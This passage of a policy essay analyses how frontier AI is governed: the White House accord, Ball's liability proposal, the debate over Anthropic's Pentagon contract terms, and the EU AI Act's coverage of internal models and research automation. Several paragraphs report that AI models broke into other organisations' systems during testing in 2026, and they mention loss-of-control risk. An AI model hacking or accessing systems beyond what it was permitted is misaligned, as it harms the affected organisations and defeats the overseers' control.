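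The Internet Governance Project adds that the more flexible the terms, the more operators tend to defer to the machine, a habit known as automation bias. Every use might be lawful and formally under human control even as fewer people exercise any judgement.

OpenAI does not leave everything to elected officials either. Its principles list uses that it will not support for any government, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgement. Some of these limits depend on existing law, but others do not, such as its refusal to support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them for those traits. On weapons, OpenAI requires people to decide matters such as the type of target and the area and duration of the operation, but not to approve every action. It can also suspend or end a partnership over sustained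 misalignment with its principles, though it may be less likely than Anthropic to use these powers.

### Promises to the White House

Johnson bases his case for voluntary guardrails on expertise. In a CNN interview in September 2026, he called Congress "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. President Trump also appealed to self-interest. He told reporters that technology executives would not let anything go wrong because "their companies are at stake", and that they would be "policing each other".

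Trump made these remarks on 29 September, the day he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

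- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the system and see that the company fixes any problems.

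The White House set dates after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer promise that they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

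The Accord has an advantage over usage policies because it covers the developer's own conduct. Its clause on unintended access addresses the summer's testing accidents. If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, far sooner than a new agency could write and enforce a regulation. The Accord also leaves room for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

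No court can enforce the Accord, however. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. A developer can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors could approve companies that meet very different standards.

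The four commitments also set no limit on how much AI research a company can automate. A company could hand all its model development to AI systems and still comply, as long as it monitored them and its auditor found its controls adequate.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how such promises can weaken. The earlier version required the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that requirement and replaced its hard commitments with "public goals", as Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). The company argued that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That may well be right for a single company, but it also makes a single company's promise fragile. An agreement among six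 leading developers reduces the problem, though each can still leave when it fears that another is pulling ahead.

Voluntary arrangements can be hard for outsiders to judge. In June 2026 Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, but the administration kept the framework confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

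Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, replied bluntly to Johnson that "tech lords" use jargon to confuse and "count on the tech illiteracy of the elected class". Johnson is surely right that developers know more about their models than Congress does. Legislators also know less about aircraft than the manufacturers do, and they deal with this by creating agencies that hire engineers. Expertise helps a company estimate a risk, but it doesn't give the company special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

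Self-interest has a mixed record as a safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep their models out of other organisations' systems, but the models broke in anyway. Both companies then disclosed the incidents themselves, which is what one would expect if Trump's argument were right.

### Suing after the harm

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, offered a more developed alternative in October 2025. His draft Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, which he explains in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would be a new but light federal statute. It relies on the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, to compensate people for harm. Ball thinks "prescriptive rules from government" on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solve.

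The draft would require two kinds of disclosure. Developers that spend enough on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers whose language models have enough users would have to publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. Ball uses two companies to show why the thresholds differ. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably had enough users to meet the second threshold but spent too little on research to meet the first. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research but had no public product, so only the first requirement would apply.

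In return, for three years the states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still apply general laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and could regulate how therapists and schools use AI. The ban would then expire, but the disclosure duties would remain.

Liability can discourage carelessness without a regulator. In negligence cases, American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test known as the Hand formula. Suppose sealing a test network costs $200,000, and leaving it open creates a 1% chance of $50 million in damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $500,000, more than the cost of sealing the network, so a developer that leaves it open is negligent under this test. A developer that expects to pay for the damage will seal the network,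 even if no legislature foresaw this kind of accident and wrote a rule against it.

The incentive fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the company in the example is worth only $10 million, its own expected loss is $100,000, and leaving the network open is cheaper than sealing it. The leading developers are worth far more, so they face this problem only when the harm is enormous. But supporters of a ban on recursive self-improvement worry about exactly such harms, and a court cannot compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control.

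Developers' contracts also weaken the remedy for their own customers. Suppose a shop pays Anthropic $6,000 a year and its Claude agent issues $90,000 in mistaken refunds. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", and its terms exclude many indirect losses and cap its liability for the rest at 12 months' fees, even for negligence, as far as the law allows. The shop could recover $6,000 at most. Someone else harmed by the agent, who never accepted the terms, would not face this cap but would have to prove who caused the harm, and the shop and Anthropic could blame each other.

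Ball's disclosure duties would help with some of this, since published safety plans give a court something to measure a developer's conduct against. The Fable 5 reversal shows that disclosure can change a company's behaviour within days. But Ball's draft deliberately leaves development of the technology unregulated, and the common law compensates people for harm that has already happened, so nobody can sue a developer for letting AI systems build its next model until someone is injured.

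## The case for binding rules made by public bodies

Several American writers concluded from the Pentagon dispute that a company and a government department should not have been negotiating these rules at all. Rozenshtein, a law professor, objected that a defense secretary and a chief executive were settling military AI policy by haggling, "with no democratic input and no durable constraints". Tillipman calls the practice "regulation by contract". Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, and the Harvard law student David Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, both asked Congress to take over. Castro, who heads a think tank, later opposed a ban on more capable AI, so people who prefer public rules do not necessarily want strict ones.

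Supporters of binding public rules make five claims between them: nobody elected the AI vendor, a contract binds only those who sign it, private terms are easy to change, the public often cannot read those terms, and private limits weaken the demand for law.

### An unelected supplier

Gantt argues that when Anthropic attaches conditions to a defence contract, it decides for almost 350 million Americans what their military may do with a technology. He agrees with both of the company's restrictions but objects that voters cannot remove the people who wrote them. Rozenshtein compares the situation to Lockheed Martin choosing an F-35's missions after selling the jet, which he says nobody would want. He also thinks a future president should be able to drop an AI supplier that refused to support work such as asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

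The aircraft comparison is weak because, as Castro points out, contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set operational limits on what they sell. A maximum load also restricts which missions an aircraft can fly. Amodei's argument about weapons, that Claude was not yet reliable enough, resembles a maximum load. His argument about surveillance is mostly different, because Claude might do that job very well and he objects to the job itself. The complaint about legitimacy therefore has more force against the surveillance term than against the weapons term.

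It also does not show that Anthropic did anything wrong. Rozenshtein accepts that companies may choose their customers and their terms. In his view, Anthropic can keep its restrictions and the Pentagon can buy from someone else, but the company's refusal cannot settle what the military ought to do. Gantt goes further and claims that a company acting in the public's name "supplants the democratic process more completely than any lobbyist does". That is hard to accept, because an oil company that persuades Congress to loosen a drilling rule has changed the law for everyone, whereas Anthropic's terms left Congress free to legislate.

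The point about legitimacy matters more when developers set limits on their own research. The risks of a model that builds its successor also fall on people who never agreed to the developer's terms and, unlike a customer, can't avoid them by switching suppliers. After Amodei first called for slower AI development, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

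### One customer and two suppliers

Suppose a federal agency wants to use an AI model to match location records it has bought to the names of people who attended a protest, and its lawyers consider this lawful. Supplier A charges $10 million a year for its model and forbids this use. Supplier B charges $11 million and allows any lawful use. The agency signs with B. Supplier A loses a customer, the agency pays an extra $1 million a year, and the protesters are no better off than if A had never objected. If Congress had prohibited the matching, the agency could not lawfully do it with either supplier's model or with one of its own.

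Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected at least one real supplier to behave like B. Tillipman reports that he told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

A supplier whose model is much better than the others can make its restrictions hard to avoid, but only while that lead lasts. In Claude's case, the government was prepared to take the model anyway. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

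A law applies more broadly than a contract only if its drafters make its scope wide enough. Bills from Sens. Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand would stop the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. If the agency in the example belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, that ban would not stop it. Supplier A's contract term could apply to every agency that bought A's model.

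### The rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy

Gantt warns that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise Anthropic's contract terms. In June, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, he wrote that shareholders would make a costly restriction harder to keep. His main evidence is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023.

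The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. Version 3.0 (2026) removed the promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could automate AI research, the company's own plan includes security research and detailed logs of its AI development. The much harder recommendation for the industry is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally.

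Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace, which it calls a "collective action problem". In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to build some of the promised safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

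Version 3.0 kept two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

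Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic may still pause, but it has not promised to. A law would remove much of the reason for this exception if it bound the rival too.

Opinions of the rewrite differ. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word. A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. This argument defends Anthropic's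 honesty but concedes Gantt's point about durability.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic (2026) lists three further revisions by the end of May in its version log. One tightened the policy by letting the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

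Other voluntary limits have tightened. On 30 November, Amodei announced new safety measures and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Rep. Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

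Anthropic's safety policy is weaker evidence about contracts than Gantt suggests, since a company can rewrite its own policy alone but needs the other party's consent to change a negotiated contract. Version 3.0 of the policy, which loosened it, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That same week, Anthropic refused to loosen its two contract terms and lost the Pentagon's business as a result. The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep the limits in place.

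Congress can also repeal a law, but that takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. This is considerably harder than getting a board decision, and much harder to do quietly. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. The text of a statute can survive both, though a new administration may interpret it more narrowly.

### Terms the public cannot read

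Tillipman objects to the secrecy because outsiders can't tell whether the OpenAI agreement's restrictions are enforceable without seeing the full text or even knowing what type of contract it is. The public learned of the amended surveillance terms from Altman's social media posts. Gantt adds that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI.

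Governments can be secretive too. Anthropic publishes its standard usage policy and every version of its safety policy, whereas the Trump administration has kept its framework for reviewing new models confidential. The argument about secrecy favours published law over negotiated contracts, but it is not a general reason to trust an agency over a company. Congress could also deal with much of the secrecy without limiting use. Rozenshtein suggests reporting requirements that would let the public see how the military uses AI.

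### Whether private limits weaken the demand for law

Gantt thinks the greatest danger of private limits is that they make people less likely to demand public ones. He argues that when a contract quietly restrains an agency, nobody protests, no legislator holds a hearing, and people who would have pushed for a law have less to gain from one.

The dispute itself seems to suggest the opposite. By 11 March 2026, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, Sen. Adam Schiff was drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March, and MeriTalk connected it to Anthropic's refusal. Gillibrand followed on 2 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, with Republican support.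 Slotkin had expected the committee to use her text, but it worked mainly from a different bill that is less specific about domestic surveillance (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from ARI, an advocacy group that favours such rules.

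Gantt concedes that the standoff "produced a spectacle". His claim is about what would have happened if the Pentagon had accepted the terms, so bills that followed a public breakdown cannot refute it. The period from 2024 to autumn 2025 is a better test, because Anthropic's restrictions were then in force and causing no trouble. Congress put nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Many were meant to speed up adoption, while others required the department to develop standards, including a common framework for assessing models. Such provisions fall short of prohibiting a use, as Gantt would predict. But Anthropic's terms were not widely known at the time, and legislators may not have been thinking about the problem.

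His argument also conflicts with his claim that Anthropic almost certainly could not have monitored some classified uses of Claude. If that claim is right, its terms might have prevented few abuses, and exposing them could still have caused the outcry that leads to a law. If the terms did prevent abuses, they may have delayed legislation, but they also protected people in the meantime.

Private policies can even give legislators something to copy. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like its own within months of the first version, and that the principles behind them helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's codes of practice. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events is consistent with it. These measures require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, much as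 the leading companies were already doing. Industry practice may have made legislation easier to pass but also kept its demands modest, which is a subtler effect than the one Gantt describes.

### Waiting for Congress

Defenders of Anthropic's restrictions reply that Congress is gridlocked, and that rejecting private limits while waiting for public ones may leave no limits at all. Gantt answers that a false sense of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. He cites the history of American surveillance law. After Watergate, the Senate's Church Committee exposed widespread domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI. The public reacted, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. It amended the act in 2008, after the exposure of further domestic surveillance, this time by the NSA.

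This history supports part of his case, since exposure did lead to a law that has lasted for almost half a century. But his account includes no company that refused to help the CIA or the FBI, so it cannot show that private refusals delay legislation. The 2008 amendments are also an awkward example of protection, because they let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each target, even when an American was on the other end.

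The timing is also worrying, because Congress acted only after the committee exposed the surveillance, which had gone on for years. A country can recover from unlawful wiretaps and reform its agencies, but a law passed after a permanent loss of control over AI systems that build their own successors would come too late. Anyone who fears that loss has reason to keep the private limits until a law is in place, unless Gantt is right that those limits delay it.

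Congress is also better able to pass defence laws than the objection assumes. It has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and in early December leaders in both chambers agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the defence bill. They had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether it would include the Senate's AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will still need some Republican votes, because most Senate bills require 60 votes to proceed and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

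### What Congress decides and what agencies decide

Public law involves both setting legal boundaries and writing detailed rules, and different bodies do each. Castro would have Congress clarify the legal boundaries for military AI and investigate whether there is enough oversight, while the Defense Department would write detailed doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. Rozenshtein would let Congress specify which AI systems the military may buy, on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Tillipman expects courts to answer some questions too.

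Gillibrand's bill would similarly have the legislature decide what is never acceptable and leave officials to judge the remaining cases as they arise. It would prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons and ban most fully autonomous weapons. Other "high-consequence" uses would need approval from senior defence officials, and Congress would have to be told.

Gantt notes that the executive could regulate autonomous weapons now, without waiting for Congress. But the Defense Department would then be regulating itself, and the next secretary could change the rules. The most important prohibitions are therefore safer in a statute.

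An agency that regulates AI developers would at least be separate from the companies it supervised. According to Mynavi News, Amodei proposes that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Congress would require the wait and set its approximate length, a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. The agency would decide whether a particular model needed more time, based on test results that legislators could not have seen when they voted.

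### Private terms above a public minimum

None of these authors wants to abolish private contract terms. Castro argues that safeguards in a model can be a further check alongside audits and legal review, because they may catch a mistake that the Pentagon's own procedures miss. For example, a statute could set a minimum by requiring one person to authorise every lethal strike, and a supplier's stricter contract could require two.

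Rozenshtein, Castro and Gantt would give the supplier different amounts of power over that extra requirement. Rozenshtein would let the supplier insist on it, at the risk of losing the sale. Castro wants the Pentagon to "retain ultimate authority over lawful use", which suggests that the department could overrule the second approval. Gantt accepts that such conditions are generally legal and common but objects to them on fundamental questions of privacy and national security, so he would probably give the supplier the least power.

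A public minimum would not by itself protect a supplier's stricter terms. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to secure "any lawful use", and a supplier that insisted on two approvals would still be asking for more than the law required. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the supplier might also risk a designation if it built the restriction into its model. Congress would have to state that suppliers may offer stricter terms and that the only penalty for refusing to drop them is losing the contract.

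Amodei wants a similar arrangement between governments, with federal law as the minimum and states free to go further in many areas. His company, Anthropic, currently does less than the minimum he proposes. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable, while he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The collective action problem explains the difference, since a company that waits three months when its rivals don't gives them a three-month advantage.

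Contracts can also extend a public duty to companies that a statute does not directly cover. The four authors do not discuss this, but Tillipman's account shows why it would be useful. When the military gets a model through another company's platform, several contracts govern its use, and the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how the model is used in the field. For such cases, federal procurement already has the flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to repeat a duty in its subcontracts. Defence contractors use these clauses to pass on rules about reporting cyberattacks.

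If Congress required a record of every target an AI system proposed, the Pentagon could put this duty in its contract with Palantir, and Palantir could put it in its contract with the developer. A developer that deleted the records would breach its contract with Palantir, which would still be responsible to the Pentagon. The companies could negotiate who paid for the storage, but they could not agree among themselves to stop keeping the records.

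## How the EU AI Act divides prohibited, conditional and permitted AI

The EU's AI Act, a binding law that sorts AI into classes, entered into force in August 2024. It applies to companies worldwide that supply AI to the EU market. The Act mostly classifies systems by their intended purpose, so most of its limits are on how AI is used. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are subject to separate requirements that increase with the model's capability. The Act does not prohibit AI research automation, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that is used only within the company that developed it.

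### Classes of use

Article 5 contains the prohibitions. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, the original list bans systems that manipulate people's decisions, classify people by their social behaviour, predict their risk of committing a crime or infer their emotions at work or school. No item on the list concerns how independently a system acts or whether it can build other AI.

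High-risk systems are legal if they meet certain conditions. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The supplier has to manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An agent that reads job applications and rejects most of them would be high-risk. A supplier can avoid the conditions for an Annex III use if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, perhaps because the system only converts CVs into a common format. It must still document that assessment and register the system.

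Some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Chatbot suppliers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and suppliers of image generators must mark the images as artificial. Almost everything else, such as a spam filter, is permitted without special requirements.

The Act has no separate class for AI agents. It defines an AI system as one that may operate "with varying levels of autonomy", but a system's level of autonomy does not determine its class. An agent that orders printer paper for a bank is permitted, while the same agent is high-risk if it decides which customers may borrow, even if a clerk approves each decision.

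The Act would not have settled the Pentagon dispute either, because Article 2(3) excludes military and national security uses. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) concludes that the Act offers no real model for governing them. A European defence ministry that wanted Claude for surveillance or weapons would also be negotiating contract terms.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the conditions on high-risk AI because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the Annex III conditions would have applied.

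| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; suppliers of older content generators had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
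| Conditions for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Conditions for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

An employer that uses AI to read its workers' moods is already breaking the law, but the supplier of a system that rejects job applicants has another year before the Act's conditions apply. A supplier that puts such a system on the market before then can keep selling it without meeting the conditions until it significantly changes the design.

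### The ban on "nudification"

One of the new prohibitions targets applications that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. It is unusually detailed and sets different tests for the company that supplies a system (the Act's "provider") and whoever uses it (the "deployer").

| Element | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing the system on the market or putting it into service | Using the system |
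| Purpose | Making such images is the system's intended purpose | The deployer's purpose is to make such images |
| Effect | Failing that, such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | No separate test |
| Exceptions | The person's explicit consent; for a system with another purpose, reasonable and adequate safeguards | The person's explicit consent; accidental results |

Suppose one company advertises an app that undresses people in photographs, and another sells a general image editor that will do the same if a customer asks. The first company breaks the law as soon as it offers the app without a reliable way to collect consent. The second breaks it only if customers can get such images repeatedly without significant technical changes and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A fashion retailer that uses the editor to change the background of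 a swimwear photograph does not break the law, even if the editor's safeguards are poor.

An authority can collect evidence on each of these points, and nobody has to prove that the company wanted to harm anyone. Advertisements and instructions show what a product is for, and an inspector can enter the same request 50 times to see whether the result is reproducible.

Other words are harder to apply. Under the amending law's preamble, safeguards are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a forbidden image. Neither the ban nor the preamble settles whether a filter that fails three times in 1,000 attempts is sufficient. The Act also leaves "use" undefined, although the word appears throughout Article 5. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it broadly,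 to cover any moment after a system has reached the market or entered service, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, warns that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves a gap, because it excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who makes a fake image of a classmate therefore does not break this ban, though he may well break national criminal law. The ban affects him indirectly, by making the tool harder to get.

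The preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make such images. A company becomes liable when it supplies the system, and a deployer becomes liable when it uses the system. This timing works for a harm that begins when a customer gets the tool. A similar ban on AI that builds its own successor would come too late if it applied only from release, because the developer would itself be using the system before then.

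### The computation threshold

The rules for general-purpose models come closer to AI research. According to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the EU's institutions added these rules while negotiating the Act, in response to a major shift in the technology. A law based on intended use was hard to apply to a model that could write poems, screen job applicants and find security holes. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which may be risky before anyone knows what aircraft it will go into.

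The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk when training the model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

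Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. Training a model with half as many parameters on the same text would take about 0.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below it.

A developer can make this calculation before training begins, which is a great advantage over having to judge whether a model is dangerous. But the number measures only the computation used in training, and a smaller model with better data may be better at AI research than a larger one. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains how the Act allows for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer whose model reaches the threshold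 must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a smaller model as presenting systemic risk because of its test results, the size and quality of its training data or its reach in the EU market.

In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule and the power to designate works more like a standard. The combination is sensible, but the Commission can designate a small model only if it knows the model exists. It is least likely to know about a model trained for a developer's own researchers.

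### Automated research in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control among the dangers they must address, alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

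The Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. According to Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, a developer that signs the Code agrees to:

- assess its models' risks along the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release;
- report to the Commission how it has used a model, and expects to use it, in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models;
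- describe in outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems for the work;
- continue developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable.

The last commitment is a real condition, and it covers use as well as sale. But the developer decides whether it has met the condition, using criteria that it largely writes itself. If its tests show that a new model can do a week of a research team's work in a day, the developer must include this result in its risk assessment. It may still let the model design the next one if it concludes that its monitoring keeps the risk acceptable. The Code does not require the developer to stop when a particular share of the work is automated, and it sets no waiting period like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed.

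Developers cannot rewrite the Code the way they can rewrite their own safety policies, and the Commission can challenge risk assessments it finds unconvincing. These constraints have little effect on models the Act does not cover.

### Models that stay inside the developer

It is an open question whether the Act would apply if an American company trained a powerful model, never sold it, and gave it to 500 of its own researchers, 40 of them in Paris, to help design the next model. Pistillo examines the question clause by clause and concludes that the Act probably would apply.

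His argument starts from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model on its own is a file of parameters. To do research, it needs software that lets it run code, read files and start experiments, and the combination is an AI system. The Act covers companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Paris researchers' use of the system would qualify. Under the preamble, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts it into service, the model counts as "placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though nobody outside the company can buy the model.

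Even if all 500 researchers worked in California, the Act might still apply, because one clause covers systems whose output is used in the EU. For example, it could apply if an office in Paris ran training code written by the Californian system.

The company's best reply is another sentence in the same preamble, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo puts this sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. The company could argue that its current products would work without the research model. The Commission could answer that designing next year's product is essential to selling it. The Commission's argument seems stronger if the company earns its money from new models, though no court has ruled on it.

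Pistillo also argues from the purpose of the law. If the Act exempted internal general-purpose models, it would still cover the narrower and generally weaker systems that companies use internally, but not the most capable ones. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that result. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

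### The exemptions for research and testing

Two exemptions complicate both the company's case and the Commission's. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The words "specifically" and "sole" exclude most frontier models, which also write emails and commercial software. A model built only to do AI research might qualify, depending on what "scientific" means.

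The Act does not define "scientific" research, but its preamble treats "product-oriented" research separately. Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's chemicals law, which draws a similar distinction by scale and purpose. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while improving the efficiency of the chips that train a company's next model would be product research.

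The analogy has limits, some of which Pistillo points out. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, so scale doesn't reliably show whether a project is science. A project's purpose can also change. A system might discover a new way for models to learn during what everyone considers basic research, and six months later the company might build its next commercial model on that discovery. If the exemption depended on purpose alone, a developer could call much of its work scientific.

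Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. In the example, the exemption applies while the company trains and tests its research model. Pistillo reads it as ending when the 500 researchers start using the model for their work. A company that disagreed could keep calling the model experimental, and because developers continually test and adjust their models, it might be hard to prove when the exemption ended.

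### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The testing accidents of summer 2026 made this a practical dispute. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission before disclosing the accidents publicly. On 2 August, days after the disclosures, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that in early September the Commission confirmed it had asked some developers about security, safety and copyright, but did not name them.

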